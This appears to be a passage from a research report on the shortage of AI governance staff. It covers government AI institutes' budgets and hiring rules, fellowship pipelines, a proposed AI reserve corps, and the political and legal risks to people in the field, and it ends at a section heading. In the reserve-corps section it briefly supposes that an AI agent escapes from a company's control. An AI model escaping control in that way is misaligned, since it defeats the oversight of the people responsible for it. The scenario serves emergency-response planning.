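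Selling vested shares is easier. Regular federal employees who must sell to avoid a conflict of interest can get a certificate that postpones the capital gains tax, although special government employees can't. Many Anthropic employees become free to sell in spring 2027, and some may then be able to join the government without this conflict. They would still have to give up any unvested shares.

### CAISSI, the UK institute and the EU AI Office

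The US government could recruit many people who have no such conflict, including academics and nonprofit staff, if CAISI had the money. ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget. If each employee costs $250,000 with benefits and overheads, that pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing power.

| Body | Budget | Staff | Pay |
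|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million a year | Small, with no recent public count | Federal scales, mostly capped at $195,200 in 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, about $89 million | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | £65,000 to £145,000 in most technical offers |
| EU AI Office | Reportedly about €46.5 million at its start | Over 125 in total in 2025 | EU staff scales, from roughly €50,000 a year for many specialists |

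CAISSI has also lacked stable leadership. The administration removed one director within days in April 2026. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and Arvind Raman, the head of CAISSI's parent agency, became acting director, according to MeriTalk. In November, CAISSI still had no permanent director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that in October the administration was planning to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring CAISSI more money. But a candidate deciding whether to leave a secure job might reasonably worry about who would be in charge by the time they were hired.

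Britain has got around its own low pay scales by adding an allowance to the salaries of AI experts. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*, lists a base salary of £74,605 and a technical allowance of £70,395 at the top technical level, for a total of £145,000. These posts are outside the civil service's usual framework for digital specialists. If 100 people receive an average allowance of £45,000, the extra cost is £4.5 million a year, or about 7 percent of the institute's budget. The civil service also has to accept that staff elsewhere on the same base salary earn much less.

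At the October 2026 exchange rate, £145,000 was worth about $195,000, almost exactly the US government's pay cap for 2025. So Britain's AI Security Institute didn't build its team by paying much more than the US government can. Its offer looks better in London, where salaries outside the biggest AI companies are lower than in San Francisco, but the institute has also recruited people who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

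Other advantages probably made up for some of the lost pay. The institute began in 2023 with the prime minister's backing, tests leading models before their release, and lets its researchers publish. It can sponsor visas for foreigners it recruits to technical posts, but the ordinary civil service nationality rules apply to everyone else, according to the AI Security Institute careers page. Technical applicants take one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews. The institute doesn't require the rigid answer formats that often puzzle outsiders applying to the civil service.

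The AI Security Institute's results have cost much more than its pay allowances. It receives £66 million a year, has priority access to publicly funded computers worth over £1.5 billion, and can award more than £15 million in research grants. A US agency with the same pay rules but a tenth of the money would not get the same results.

The institute has lost senior people too. Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, left after two years to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, with plans to start a nonprofit there. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving describes the role as a favourite job and gives family reasons for the move. The institute has replaced its leaders more successfully than CAISSI. By late November 2026 it had two directors, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

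In November, the institute had no open technical vacancies. It may have filled its posts or reached the limit of its budget, so the lack of vacancies is only weak evidence that Britain has enough specialists. The institute will probably add jobs, because in October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it another £120 million, almost two years of its current funding. The number of people this can pay for depends on how many years it has to cover. The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will want to hire some of the same specialists.

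The European AI Office has a larger task than either institute, because it enforces the EU's AI Act against the companies that develop general-purpose models. It can't leave enforcement to volunteers or outside testers. McAleese counted only 50 people working on AI safety there, since most of the other staff work in areas such as innovation policy and research funding. Many of its technical specialists are contract agents, EU employees on fixed-term contracts that usually last no more than six years in total. EU officials pay a special EU tax in place of national income tax, so their pay is better than it looks, but it is still far below what AI companies offer. The office must also normally hire EU citizens, which has excluded most British experts since Brexit.

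### A reserve corps for AI emergencies

LawAI proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, which could avoid some of these hiring problems and the wait for a clearance. Members would be cleared in advance, and an agency would finish the slow paperwork long before it needed them. In an emergency, the agency would call them up as special government employees for up to 130 days a year, and their companies could keep paying them.

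No agency is an obvious home for the corps. The White House has prestige but little experience running operations, and a new president could drop the programme. The Department of Energy has plenty of scientists, but emergency response is not its main job. The Department of Homeland Security handles emergencies, but several researchers at leading AI companies said in interviews that they would be less willing to join a programme there. CAISI has the most AI expertise but probably the least capacity to take on another duty.

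Former officials warned LawAI that civilian reserves are prone to confusion over who is in charge. LawAI suggests holding joint exercises, perhaps twice a year, alongside AI conferences that many reservists would attend anyway. If the corps had 300 members who each trained for ten days a year, training alone would take 3,000 working days, or about 13 full-time staff.

Employers could also refuse to release reservists when the government most needed them. If an AI agent escaped from a company's control, that company would want to keep its best security engineers, and its competitors might need theirs to check their own systems for the same fault. Conflict-of-interest law would also limit who could serve, since the people who understood the escaped agent best would probably own shares in the company that built it. The government could partly avoid these problems by recruiting more reservists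 from universities and nonprofits, or by planning for the company's engineers to help without becoming federal employees.

The proposal is still good for emergencies, but it would help much less with unstaffed work that needs someone every week, such as keeping a set of model tests up to date. LawAI leaves the question of permanent jobs in preventing AI risks to other research.

### Who could remove each obstacle

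CAISSI's size depends mainly on how much money Congress gives it. Another $10 million would double its budget and, on the assumption above, pay for about 40 more people. By the doubling test, CAISSI could probably fill many of those posts within a year if it recruited from universities and nonprofits for unclassified projects. The country would gain much less if all the recruits came from the few nonprofits that already test models. Congress could also pay for recruiters who understand AI, to speed up hiring. More money would not stabilize the agency's leadership, but Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a law that makes the centre permanent.

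Private donors can do the most by funding IPA assignments. Ten researchers at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, which is a quarter of CAISSI's budget but a trivial sum for a large AI donor. The agency would have to want them, and some agencies will hesitate because critics have attacked privately paid government fellows. Donors could also make the route faster by helping more nonprofits through their first assignment. An agency can certify a nonprofit as eligible only when the nonprofit has a particular person to lend, but the certification is then permanent and other agencies can generally rely on it.

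The executive branch could speed up hiring without new money or a new law. OPM could create a Schedule A exemption for AI experts, and agencies could agree in advance how to handle common conflicts of interest. But only Congress can raise the pay cap or let AI companies lend staff under the IPA.

Such a law could be short. Congress regularly creates special hiring powers in its annual defence bill, often in a sentence or two, and some let the agency set its own pay. The bill for 2023 authorised the State Department to appoint up to 25 people to cyber posts outside the normal process. A similar clause for CAISSI could let it offer salaries of $400,000 to a few people it can't otherwise attract. CAISSI would also need more money, because 25 people at that salary would use up its entire budget.

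Opening the IPA to companies would reach more experts than a higher salary would, but it is riskier, because the companies would be lending staff to the body that tests their models. Congress could limit these loans to work that doesn't affect the lender or its close competitors. That would exclude much model testing but leave plenty of work on cybersecurity, biological threats and the verification of international agreements.

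## Why are there so few steps between a first fellowship and a senior post?

Higher pay and faster hiring help an agency only if there are experienced people to hire. Beginners can enter AI governance in several ways, but few jobs let them spend the next five years becoming experts.

The usual path starts with a short course, often part-time and online, followed by a full-time fellowship of about three months spent on a supervised project. The fellow may then do a second fellowship or a contract of six months to two years before getting a lasting job and eventually running a team or an organisation. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations recommended ways to prepare. They most often named the courses of BlueDot, a training organisation, followed by the Talos Fellowship in European AI policy, MATS and GovAI's fellowships. The published ranking covers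 ways to learn, not where the leaders had found their staff, but Talos Network now tells donors that the survey ranked it second in the world as a source of AI policy talent.

### Where people leave the path

Most applicants for a first fellowship are not selected. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's (IAPS) *2025 Year in Review* (2025) give totals for their programmes. MATS, where most fellows do technical research, breaks down its summer 2026 applicants by subject in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026).

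| Programme | Applications | Places or offers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI fellowship, 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.45% |
| IAPS fellowship, 2025 | Over 5,600 | 29 | 0.5% |
| MATS policy and strategy track | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| MATS technical governance track | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |

MATS applicants could choose several tracks, so its two rows overlap.

More people leave after the fellowship. About 40 percent of GovAI's alumni are not in a longer-term AI governance job a year later. At Talos, 58 of the 83 people who finished between 2022 and 2025, or 70 percent, moved into relevant work. Horizon places people in US government offices and think tanks for one to two years, and reports that over 90 percent of its alumni went on to full-time policy or government roles (Horizon 2026).

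Longer placements may lead to jobs more reliably, but these figures can't show it. Horizon counts any policy or government role, including work on biotechnology, while GovAI counts only roles in AI governance. The programmes also select different kinds of people. None of them seems to publish how many alumni hold senior posts five years on, though GovAI may soon be able to, because it recently built its first full database of alumni careers.

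GovAI's staffing gives some idea of how the number of posts falls at each step. In 2025, it hosted 81 three-month fellows and 15 research scholars on one-year posts, and offered three former scholars "more permanent" jobs as research fellows. Many fellows never wanted to stay at GovAI, so three out of 81 isn't a success rate. GovAI (2026) advertises even the research fellow job as a two-year contract that it may renew.

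Some people take one fellowship after another. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a British diplomat with ten years' service who had just completed a fellowship at GovAI. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, lists Anthropic's fellowship among its alumni's destinations. More than half the fellows in IAPS's last cohort extended their stay by 4 to 12 weeks, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. Participants in CNAS's 2022 focus groups similarly described spending years in US national security in "serial internships" that led only to more internships.

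A second fellowship makes sense for someone changing subject, but it is a poor use of a year for someone who could already do the job and only needs to convince an employer. In a voluntary alumni survey by MATS (2026), 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills and 30 with strengthening their CV, so the credential seems to matter nearly as much as the training.

### Why the middle is thin

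Short contracts are part of the explanation. Someone who does a three-month fellowship, extends it by three months, spends a year as a visiting scholar and then gets a two-year contract will have worked for three and a half years without a permanent job. IAPS pays senior fellows $24,000 for three months, a rate of $96,000 a year. A 24-year-old might happily accept those terms, but a civil servant with children and a pension would have to leave a secure job for a stipend that lasts three months. Nonprofits could offer longer contracts if they had longer grants, but one that knows its income for only the next two years can hardly promise a job beyond then.

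Small organisations also have few levels. The organisations in McAleese's 2025 count had an average of 11 non-technical staff. An organisation of that size might have a director, two managers and eight other staff, so a good researcher gets promoted only when a manager leaves or the organisation grows. GovAI, which ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, can offer more chances for promotion. When Luca Righetti stopped leading its threat modelling team to do hands-on biosecurity work, John Halstead, a former research scholar, took over, but he already had extensive experience of running research teams.

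University professorships could fill part of this gap, because a tenured professor can work on one subject for decades and train doctoral students in it. But McAleese counted few people at university centres. Departments usually award tenure for contributions to an established discipline, and a paper on how to inspect data centres may not help much towards tenure in law, political science or computer science.

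Some specialisms have only one employer. An American civil servant who runs unclassified safety tests on leading models can do that work at the federal AI testing centre and almost nowhere else in the government. If they fall out with their manager or the post ends, they have to change subject or join a company. Knowing this, a sensible person might choose a broader specialism at the start.

AI companies hire many of the people who would otherwise fill mid-level posts. MATS counts more than 200 of its alumni at a group of employers that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, some nonprofits and the UK AI Security Institute. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes a programme that places technologists as advisers in Congress for about a year. A third of its fellows then return to industry in more policy-oriented roles. People at companies can still do useful governance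 work, such as writing safety rules. But they no longer supervise juniors at a nonprofit or an agency, and they can't credibly act as outside critics of their employer.

### Why employers and applicants both complain

Employers complain that they cannot find people and well-qualified applicants complain that they cannot get hired, but they are mostly talking about different jobs. The hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could lead work on their own from the start. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* lists chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, recruiting leads and programme managers as hard to find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence, also concludes that the field probably needs more leaders, but warns that many of the available sources are outdated or unreliable.

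Most applicants for a first job need a supervisor. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS concluded that a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors was making employers extremely selective. A manager who has time to supervise only one new junior will choose the best of several hundred applicants, and may turn away dozens who could have done the work.

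MATS's figures for summer 2026 give a rough idea of how many good applicants miss out. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed an automated screen for a minimum standard, and 804 got as far as applying to particular mentors. Mentors ranked 189 of them as people they might take. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list, or one person for every two offers. The number of good applicants is probably higher than 189, because a mentor with one place has little reason to rank ten people, but it is unlikely to be close to 2,000. Both complaints therefore have some basis, at least in a programme that mostly does technical research.

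This selectiveness takes up a lot of applicants' time. *New talent is coming to AI safety* estimates that they might collectively spend thousands of hours applying for a single job. If each of GovAI's 18,000 applications took three hours, which is a guess, the total would be 54,000 hours, or about 27 years of full-time work. The 81 successful applicants spent only about 20 years in the fellowship between them. The same article suggests that employers recruit jointly or share a list of candidates whom one of them has already assessed. MATS's waiting list would be a good starting point for a shared list.

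The argument under lukeprog's post in May 2026 was partly about whether funders need senior people. Scott Alexander recalled Hazell describing the grantmakers in short supply as relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years' work experience. Alexander said that, if so, the shortage was no surprise, but the advertisements should have made the requirement clear. lukeprog disagreed and named four people, including Hazell, whom Coefficient had hired straight from university or around graduate school. All four had directed large sums within 18 months.

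Hazell agreed that grantmakers need not be senior, but thought senior people were much scarcer than juniors, partly because, as lukeprog had described, existing managers can take on only so many juniors. Robi Rahman replied that Coefficient should hire more managers. That would help, but the best candidates would have some experience in AI safety grantmaking, and few people do.

Other commenters doubted that the path was as open as lukeprog suggested. Jenna Parr pointed out that all four of the young recruits had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Another commenter posted a rejection email that listed earlier exposure to AI safety, biosecurity or a neighbouring field among the things that had helped candidates stand out. Newcomers need somewhere to get that exposure. Peter Slattery proposed letting people start with very small grants or part-time grantmaking, then giving larger budgets to those who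 did well. This would add one of the missing steps at little cost and test people on the actual work instead of on an application form.

### What happens when a programme doubles its intake

A simple model with invented numbers shows why more fellowships don't quickly produce more senior people. A programme takes 100 people a year, 20 of them become senior after six years, and each senior person can supervise four juniors. If the programme doubles its intake, it immediately needs 25 more supervisors for the 100 extra juniors, but it gets no extra senior people for six years.

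The shortage gets worse if juniors need supervision for more than a year, for example, if half of each intake leaves after the first year and the other half works under supervision for another five.

| Year after doubling | Extra juniors | Extra supervisors needed | Extra senior people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| 6 | 350 | 88 | 0 |
| 7 | 350 | 88 | 20 |
| 9 | 350 | 88 | 60 |
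| 11 | 350 | 88 | 100 |

The programme catches up only in the eleventh year, and only if all the new senior people stay and are willing to manage. Until then, it has to recruit supervisors from outside or give each existing supervisor about eight juniors instead of four, in which case the juniors will probably learn less.

Keeping people produces senior staff much faster than admitting more people does. In the model, 30 of the 50 people who reach their sixth year never become senior. If better contracts led ten of those 30 to stay and take on more responsibility, the programme would have ten more senior people the next year, enough to supervise 40 juniors.

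Existing programmes have been growing mostly at entry level. GovAI planned to go from 81 fellows in 2025 to around 100 in 2026, but only from 15 one-year scholars to 18 or 20. It also hoped to expand its research team of 17 by 25 to 50 percent, or four to eight posts. IAPS expects to take up to 45 fellows in spring 2027, compared with 29 in 2025, and MATS (2026) is moving to three fellowships a year.

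AI could either reduce or increase the number of junior posts. Models now do much of the background research and coding that juniors used to learn from, and MATS concluded from its interviews that automation was raising the standard a human has to reach. That removes some of the lowest steps. But models could also catch mistakes in drafts before supervisors read them, saving enough time for one supervisor to take on six juniors instead of four. Even if there were more juniors, a donor who expects the next three years to be decisive can't wait for this year's fellows to become senior.

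### Training for research and for advocacy

The first steps also lead more towards research than towards persuading legislators. In 2025, a former staff member of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had closed, counted more than ten AI safety fellowships for research and none that trained people to go directly into advocacy. An advocate has to get a meeting with a legislator's staff, explain a risk in a few minutes, suggest wording for a bill and find other groups to support it, and writing a long report teaches very little of this.

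Since then, training has become somewhat more practical. GovAI has repeated its track for people who don't want to do research, and its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026) welcomes applicants with experience in issue advocacy. Past fellows on a similar track at IAPS have run policy workshops and helped assess grant applications. MATS has added a track for founders and people who want to build the field.

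These tracks mostly teach AI governance to people who already have a practical skill. There still doesn't seem to be an AI safety fellowship that mainly teaches people how to win support for legislation. So the claim from 2025 is still roughly right, though someone who learned advocacy elsewhere can now enter AI governance more easily.

TechCongress and Horizon come closest to filling the gap, because their fellows experience advocacy as its recipients. TechCongress starts with a three-week orientation that includes workshops on floor procedure, committees and memo writing. Khan (2026), in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, describes the aim as giving people "a master's in Congress". The fellows work for a legislator or committee and, under congressional ethics rules, can't campaign for an outside group until the fellowship ends. About a third then go to civil society organisations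 or think tanks. But TechCongress placed only 15 people in January 2026, across all technology subjects, so a third is about five people a year.

An advocacy fellowship could recruit people who have campaigned on climate change or public health and already know how a bill gets through a committee. They would need to learn enough about AI to answer a sceptical staffer's questions, which should take months rather than years. Finding organisations with the money to employ them afterwards might be harder.

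### What happened when one donor left nuclear policy

Nuclear policy is an older field with many of the middle steps that AI governance lacks, such as university chairs and government laboratories. But its nonprofits relied heavily on the MacArthur Foundation, which provided roughly half of foundation money for nuclear policy in the late 2010s. In 2021, the foundation announced that it would leave the field by the end of 2023, after an evaluation found no clear route to its programme's ambitious goal. Russia's invasion of Ukraine seven months after the announcement raised interest in nuclear expertise while much of the funding for it was ending.

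The other foundations would have had to double their giving to replace MacArthur completely. The Carnegie Corporation stayed in the field, and Longview Philanthropy opened a fund for nuclear weapons policy, though it was much smaller than MacArthur's programme. There does not seem to be a public record of how many posts disappeared or what happened to the people in them. The loss probably fell mainly on think tanks and campaign groups, which pay salaries out of grants, since tenured professors and physicists at weapons laboratories would have kept their jobs.

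The field still has experienced people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* describes a new programme that teaches mid-career security practitioners about AI and nuclear weapons. The programme had over 100 applicants, and its first cohort includes people from the US military, civilian agencies and national laboratories. Most of those employers do not depend on foundations, so they can retain expertise when a donor loses interest.

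AI governance has much less to fall back on. If Coefficient left the field, the federal AI testing centre could not afford to hire many of the people who lost their jobs. Talos has received most of its money from Coefficient and is now trying to raise €200,000 elsewhere, partly because some European institutions hesitate to accept staff whose pay comes entirely from one American donor. Having several funders would therefore open up more placements and make existing ones safer.

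### Longer posts and experienced recruits

An endowed post continues even if the donor loses interest, because the salary comes from the income on an invested gift. The political scientist Vipin Narang, who holds a chair in nuclear security at MIT endowed by the Stanton Foundation, left for a senior job at the Pentagon in 2022 and returned to the university in 2024. A think tank researcher on a two-year grant could not count on having a job to come back to.

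If an endowment pays out 4 percent a year, a post that costs $250,000 a year needs a gift of $6.25 million. Ten such posts would cost about 6 percent of what Good Ventures expected to spend on AI in 2026. But the money might be tied to a subject that matters much less in ten years, and a donor who expects most of the danger sooner would do better to spend it now.

The best evidence on long grants comes from medical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds scientists for renewable terms of several years and tolerates early failure. In 2011, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso found that these scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary NIH grants. This suggests that long grants allow better work, but it doesn't show whether they keep people in a field. AI governance has no comparable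 evidence on either point.

Recruiting people in mid-career is the quickest way to get more supervisors, and several programmes have begun to try it. TechCongress has a separate 13-month track for people with at least eight years' experience. Horizon (2026) offers money and introductions through its career accelerator to professionals who need to bridge a gap of 3 to 12 months while they move into AI policy. Talos planned to launch a Policy Leaders Programme in 2026 for people with ten or more years' experience, who it hopes will step directly into senior posts or found organisations.

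Some very senior people are willing to take a fellowship. Yvette Bourcicot, a former principal deputy assistant secretary of the US Army with more than two decades in national security and technology policy, joined IAPS's programme and worked on implementing state AI safety laws. But there is little evidence beyond individual cases. TechCongress doesn't separate its mid-career fellows' later jobs from those of its other fellows, and Talos calls the idea that experienced fellows achieve more "still untested".

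A reader of Talos's fundraising appeal asked whether its fellows reduce risk more than the people the same employers would otherwise have hired. This is a serious objection for junior posts, because an employer with hundreds of applicants would probably have found someone nearly as good. It matters less for senior posts if employers are right that they often have no other suitable candidate.

Talos estimates that a 12-month senior placement costs €50,000 and a 6-month junior one €20,000, so a senior person costs only a quarter more per year. Twenty-five senior placements would cost €1.25 million, half of Talos's projected budget for 2026. In the invented model, those 25 people would be all the extra supervisors the larger programme needs in its first year if they could supervise immediately, but many could not. A former civil servant can explain on the first day how a ministry works, but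 may need several months to learn to judge a junior's paper on model testing.

If its budget doubled, an organisation could fill its junior posts within weeks. It could probably fill some senior posts within a year by recruiting from outside the field. If it insisted on people who had come up through AI safety fellowships, it would wait several years. Senior recruits also need a job to go to when their placement ends. A donor could ask the host to commit at the start to a permanent post for anyone who does well, and could promise to cover part of the salary for the first few years.

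## What do people and organisations risk by taking this work on?

Even a permanent post won't attract everyone who could do the job. Some candidates worry that they could lose it for political reasons, or that the work will mark them as partisan and make it harder to return to industry or government. Organisations can face legal bills, and an accusation against one can also harm its staff, its sources and the groups it works with.

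### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, the federal AI testing centre. He left after four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk says the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

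The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published a milder version. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department had chosen Burns but switched to Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and gave no reason for the change. The site corrected the article, which had first said that Burns would leave CAISI. Mitchell (2026) repeated the onboarding version in July in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*. But in November the Associated Press story carried by ABC News described a director "hired and then fired within days".

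These accounts may agree about the timing, since someone four days into a federal job is usually still being onboarded. They differ on the reason. The Post's explanation is plausible because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. But the department's statement did not mention Anthropic, and the public evidence for the motive comes from unnamed sources.

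If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of the same experience that qualified him for it. Few people outside the leading AI companies have tested an unreleased model, so CAISI's best candidates will often have worked for one of those companies. These candidates normally have to give up a salary and unvested shares before they start, and now have reason to fear that the new job could end within a week. They also can't know which company will be out of favour next. Burns had worked at OpenAI too, and none of the accounts suggests that anyone objected to that.

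Officials can also lose their posts because of who hired them. *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired by Biden* (Political Wire, April 2025) quoted a report that the new administration had quickly pushed out most of the AI experts its predecessor had recruited, while agencies were looking for people with the same experience. Many of those experts had worked on tasks such as shortening Social Security waits, so probably few of the lost posts were in catastrophic-risk governance. But a specialist deciding whether to join a government would still consider this risk.

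### Leaving a company and going back

People who criticise an AI company from inside risk their income as well as their job. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Coxon pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation, but he still faced personal scrutiny. The next day, Bolt (2026) wrote on the conservative site Townhall, in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, that new information raised questions about the resignation.

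In October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers after the company fired safety researchers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

There doesn't seem to be a documented case of an AI company refusing to hire someone because they had worked in governance. GovAI's alumni go to Google DeepMind and other companies, and about a third of TechCongress fellows return to industry. The risk of being turned down is probably much greater for public critics than for someone who has spent two years writing testing standards.

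### The case against privately paid fellows

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through Horizon, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 with a grant of nearly $3 million. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

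Critics thought the arrangement gave a private donor influence over public law. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. This objection applies even if the donor gives no orders and the fellow acts in good faith, because a donor can change the advice a senator hears by choosing which kind of expert to pay for.

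The donor also had ties to companies that Congress was considering regulating. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board, and a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy was married to Anthropic's president. Some experts close to this network favoured licences for developers of advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply.

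A legislator could also easily mistake one donor's priorities for a consensus. Open Philanthropy had given $97 million to CSET and, in two months of 2023, more than $15 million to RAND. A senator might hear similar warnings from an aide, a RAND witness and a CSET witness without knowing that the same donor funded all three. One RAND researcher had sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff and asked recipients of an email about it to keep the document off the public internet. RAND said the document wasn't final. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from and compared the programme to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that only appeared to be independent.

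Horizon replied that it pursues no policy goals, does not screen fellows for belief in long-term AI risks and does not steer them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy denied any financial motive, and Moskovitz promised to give any returns from Anthropic to philanthropy. A spokesman also argued that rules for the most powerful models would cost large companies more than small ones. Several offices stressed that their own staff supervised the fellows. Other organisations had long paid for congressional fellows, which the law allows.

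The critics had the stronger argument on disclosure. Horizon named its fellows on its website, but a voter would have had to trace the money through another organisation, and neither Horizon nor Open Philanthropy would say how much of the later funding came from Open Philanthropy. The argument for a ban is weaker. Politico reported no example of a donor telling a fellow what to write, and an AI fellow who couldn't work on AI would be of little use to a senator. Congress could remove most of the problem by paying for its own experts. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary.

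The programme survived, but the accusation kept being repeated. Fortune (2023) summarised Politico's report as describing an organisation that "covertly" wielded influence. Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated Stretton's charge of a conflict of interest. By then, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and many fellows had received full-time job offers from government. The Examiner treated those offers as evidence of lasting influence, but they also show that people who had seen the fellows' work wanted to keep them.

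### Foreign-agent law

In a November 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general whether GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or organisation, to register and disclose their activities and payments. Wilfully failing to register can lead to five years in prison.

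Cruz argued that GovAI was a British organisation with British leadership and only a virtual office in the United States. Its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington, commented on proposed federal policies and spoken at a Senate forum. It was about to host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. The law exempts academic work, but only for people who do nothing else, and the Justice Department had advised in 2023 that anyone who engaged in any political activity would lose the exemption.

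The argument was serious because the act defines political activity very broadly. But the letter is unclear about who was acting for whom. It accuses GovAI of failing to register as an agent, then describes it as the principal, the party an agent represents. If the British government was the principal, hosting a conference with it doesn't show that GovAI was following its orders. If GovAI was the principal, that leaves open who in the United States was working on its behalf. The letter also describes GovAI's focus as "left-wing social policy", which is an odd description of an organisation that studies catastrophic risks.

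GovAI told FedScoop that it was strictly independent and would cooperate with the authorities if required (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*). There seems to be no public sign that the department ever acted on the letter, but the Senate Commerce Committee had already made the accusation public under the headline *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

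In July 2026, six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that campaign on AI. Their letter, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), is mostly about opposition to data centres and a network of left-wing nonprofits linked to Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China. It names no organisation that works on catastrophic risk. But the representatives also ask whether any group doing public advocacy on AI infrastructure or export controls should register, and export controls are a large part of AI governance. Separately, the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI about foreign influence and "billionaire-backed activism" meant to slow AI development, according to *PTF Report Spurs Congressional Calls for FBI Investigation Into Foreign Donors* in Grant County Beat, which was written by the advocacy group that prompted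 the request.

The concern about foreign influence is reasonable. The July letter cites an OpenAI report that influence operations linked to China were targeting American debates about AI. But suspicion of foreign contacts does the most harm to work that requires them. Someone designing a way for the United States and China to verify an agreement has to talk to Chinese experts, and may need legal advice before passing on what they learn to an American official.

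### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can also impose legal costs on its critics without suing them. In 2025, OpenAI was defending a lawsuit in which Elon Musk sought to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. Its lawyers used the case to subpoena nonprofits, demanding documents under threat of court penalties. By October, at least seven had disclosed receiving subpoenas, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

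One was the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. OpenAI wanted the names of all the group's funders, the amount and date of each contribution, and the group's documents on OpenAI's governance and restructuring. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. It had also published a report based partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, so full compliance would have revealed its sources to OpenAI.

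Encode, a three-person nonprofit, had worked on SB 53, California's law on the safety of advanced AI. OpenAI asked Encode for its communications about that law, which had no obvious connection to Musk. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, received a subpoena at home during dinner. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, he called the episode the "most stressful period of my professional life".

OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company was trying to find out whether Musk or other competitors were behind its critics. Encode had filed a brief in the Musk case opposing the restructuring. Kwon also said that it was normal for a sheriff to deliver a subpoena, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. A company can reasonably ask whether its opponent in a lawsuit pays the people who file briefs against it, but the requests went much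 further than the question or two this would have taken. A judge who had allowed some inquiries into Musk's plans said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain.

Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, publicly criticised the subpoenas "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He also thought Musk really was out to get the company.

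Johnston's lawyers told him he did not have to hand over everything, but when he applied for legal insurance, every insurer turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Even so, a group of three loses a third of its work for a month if one person spends that month on a subpoena.

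### The accusations of 2026

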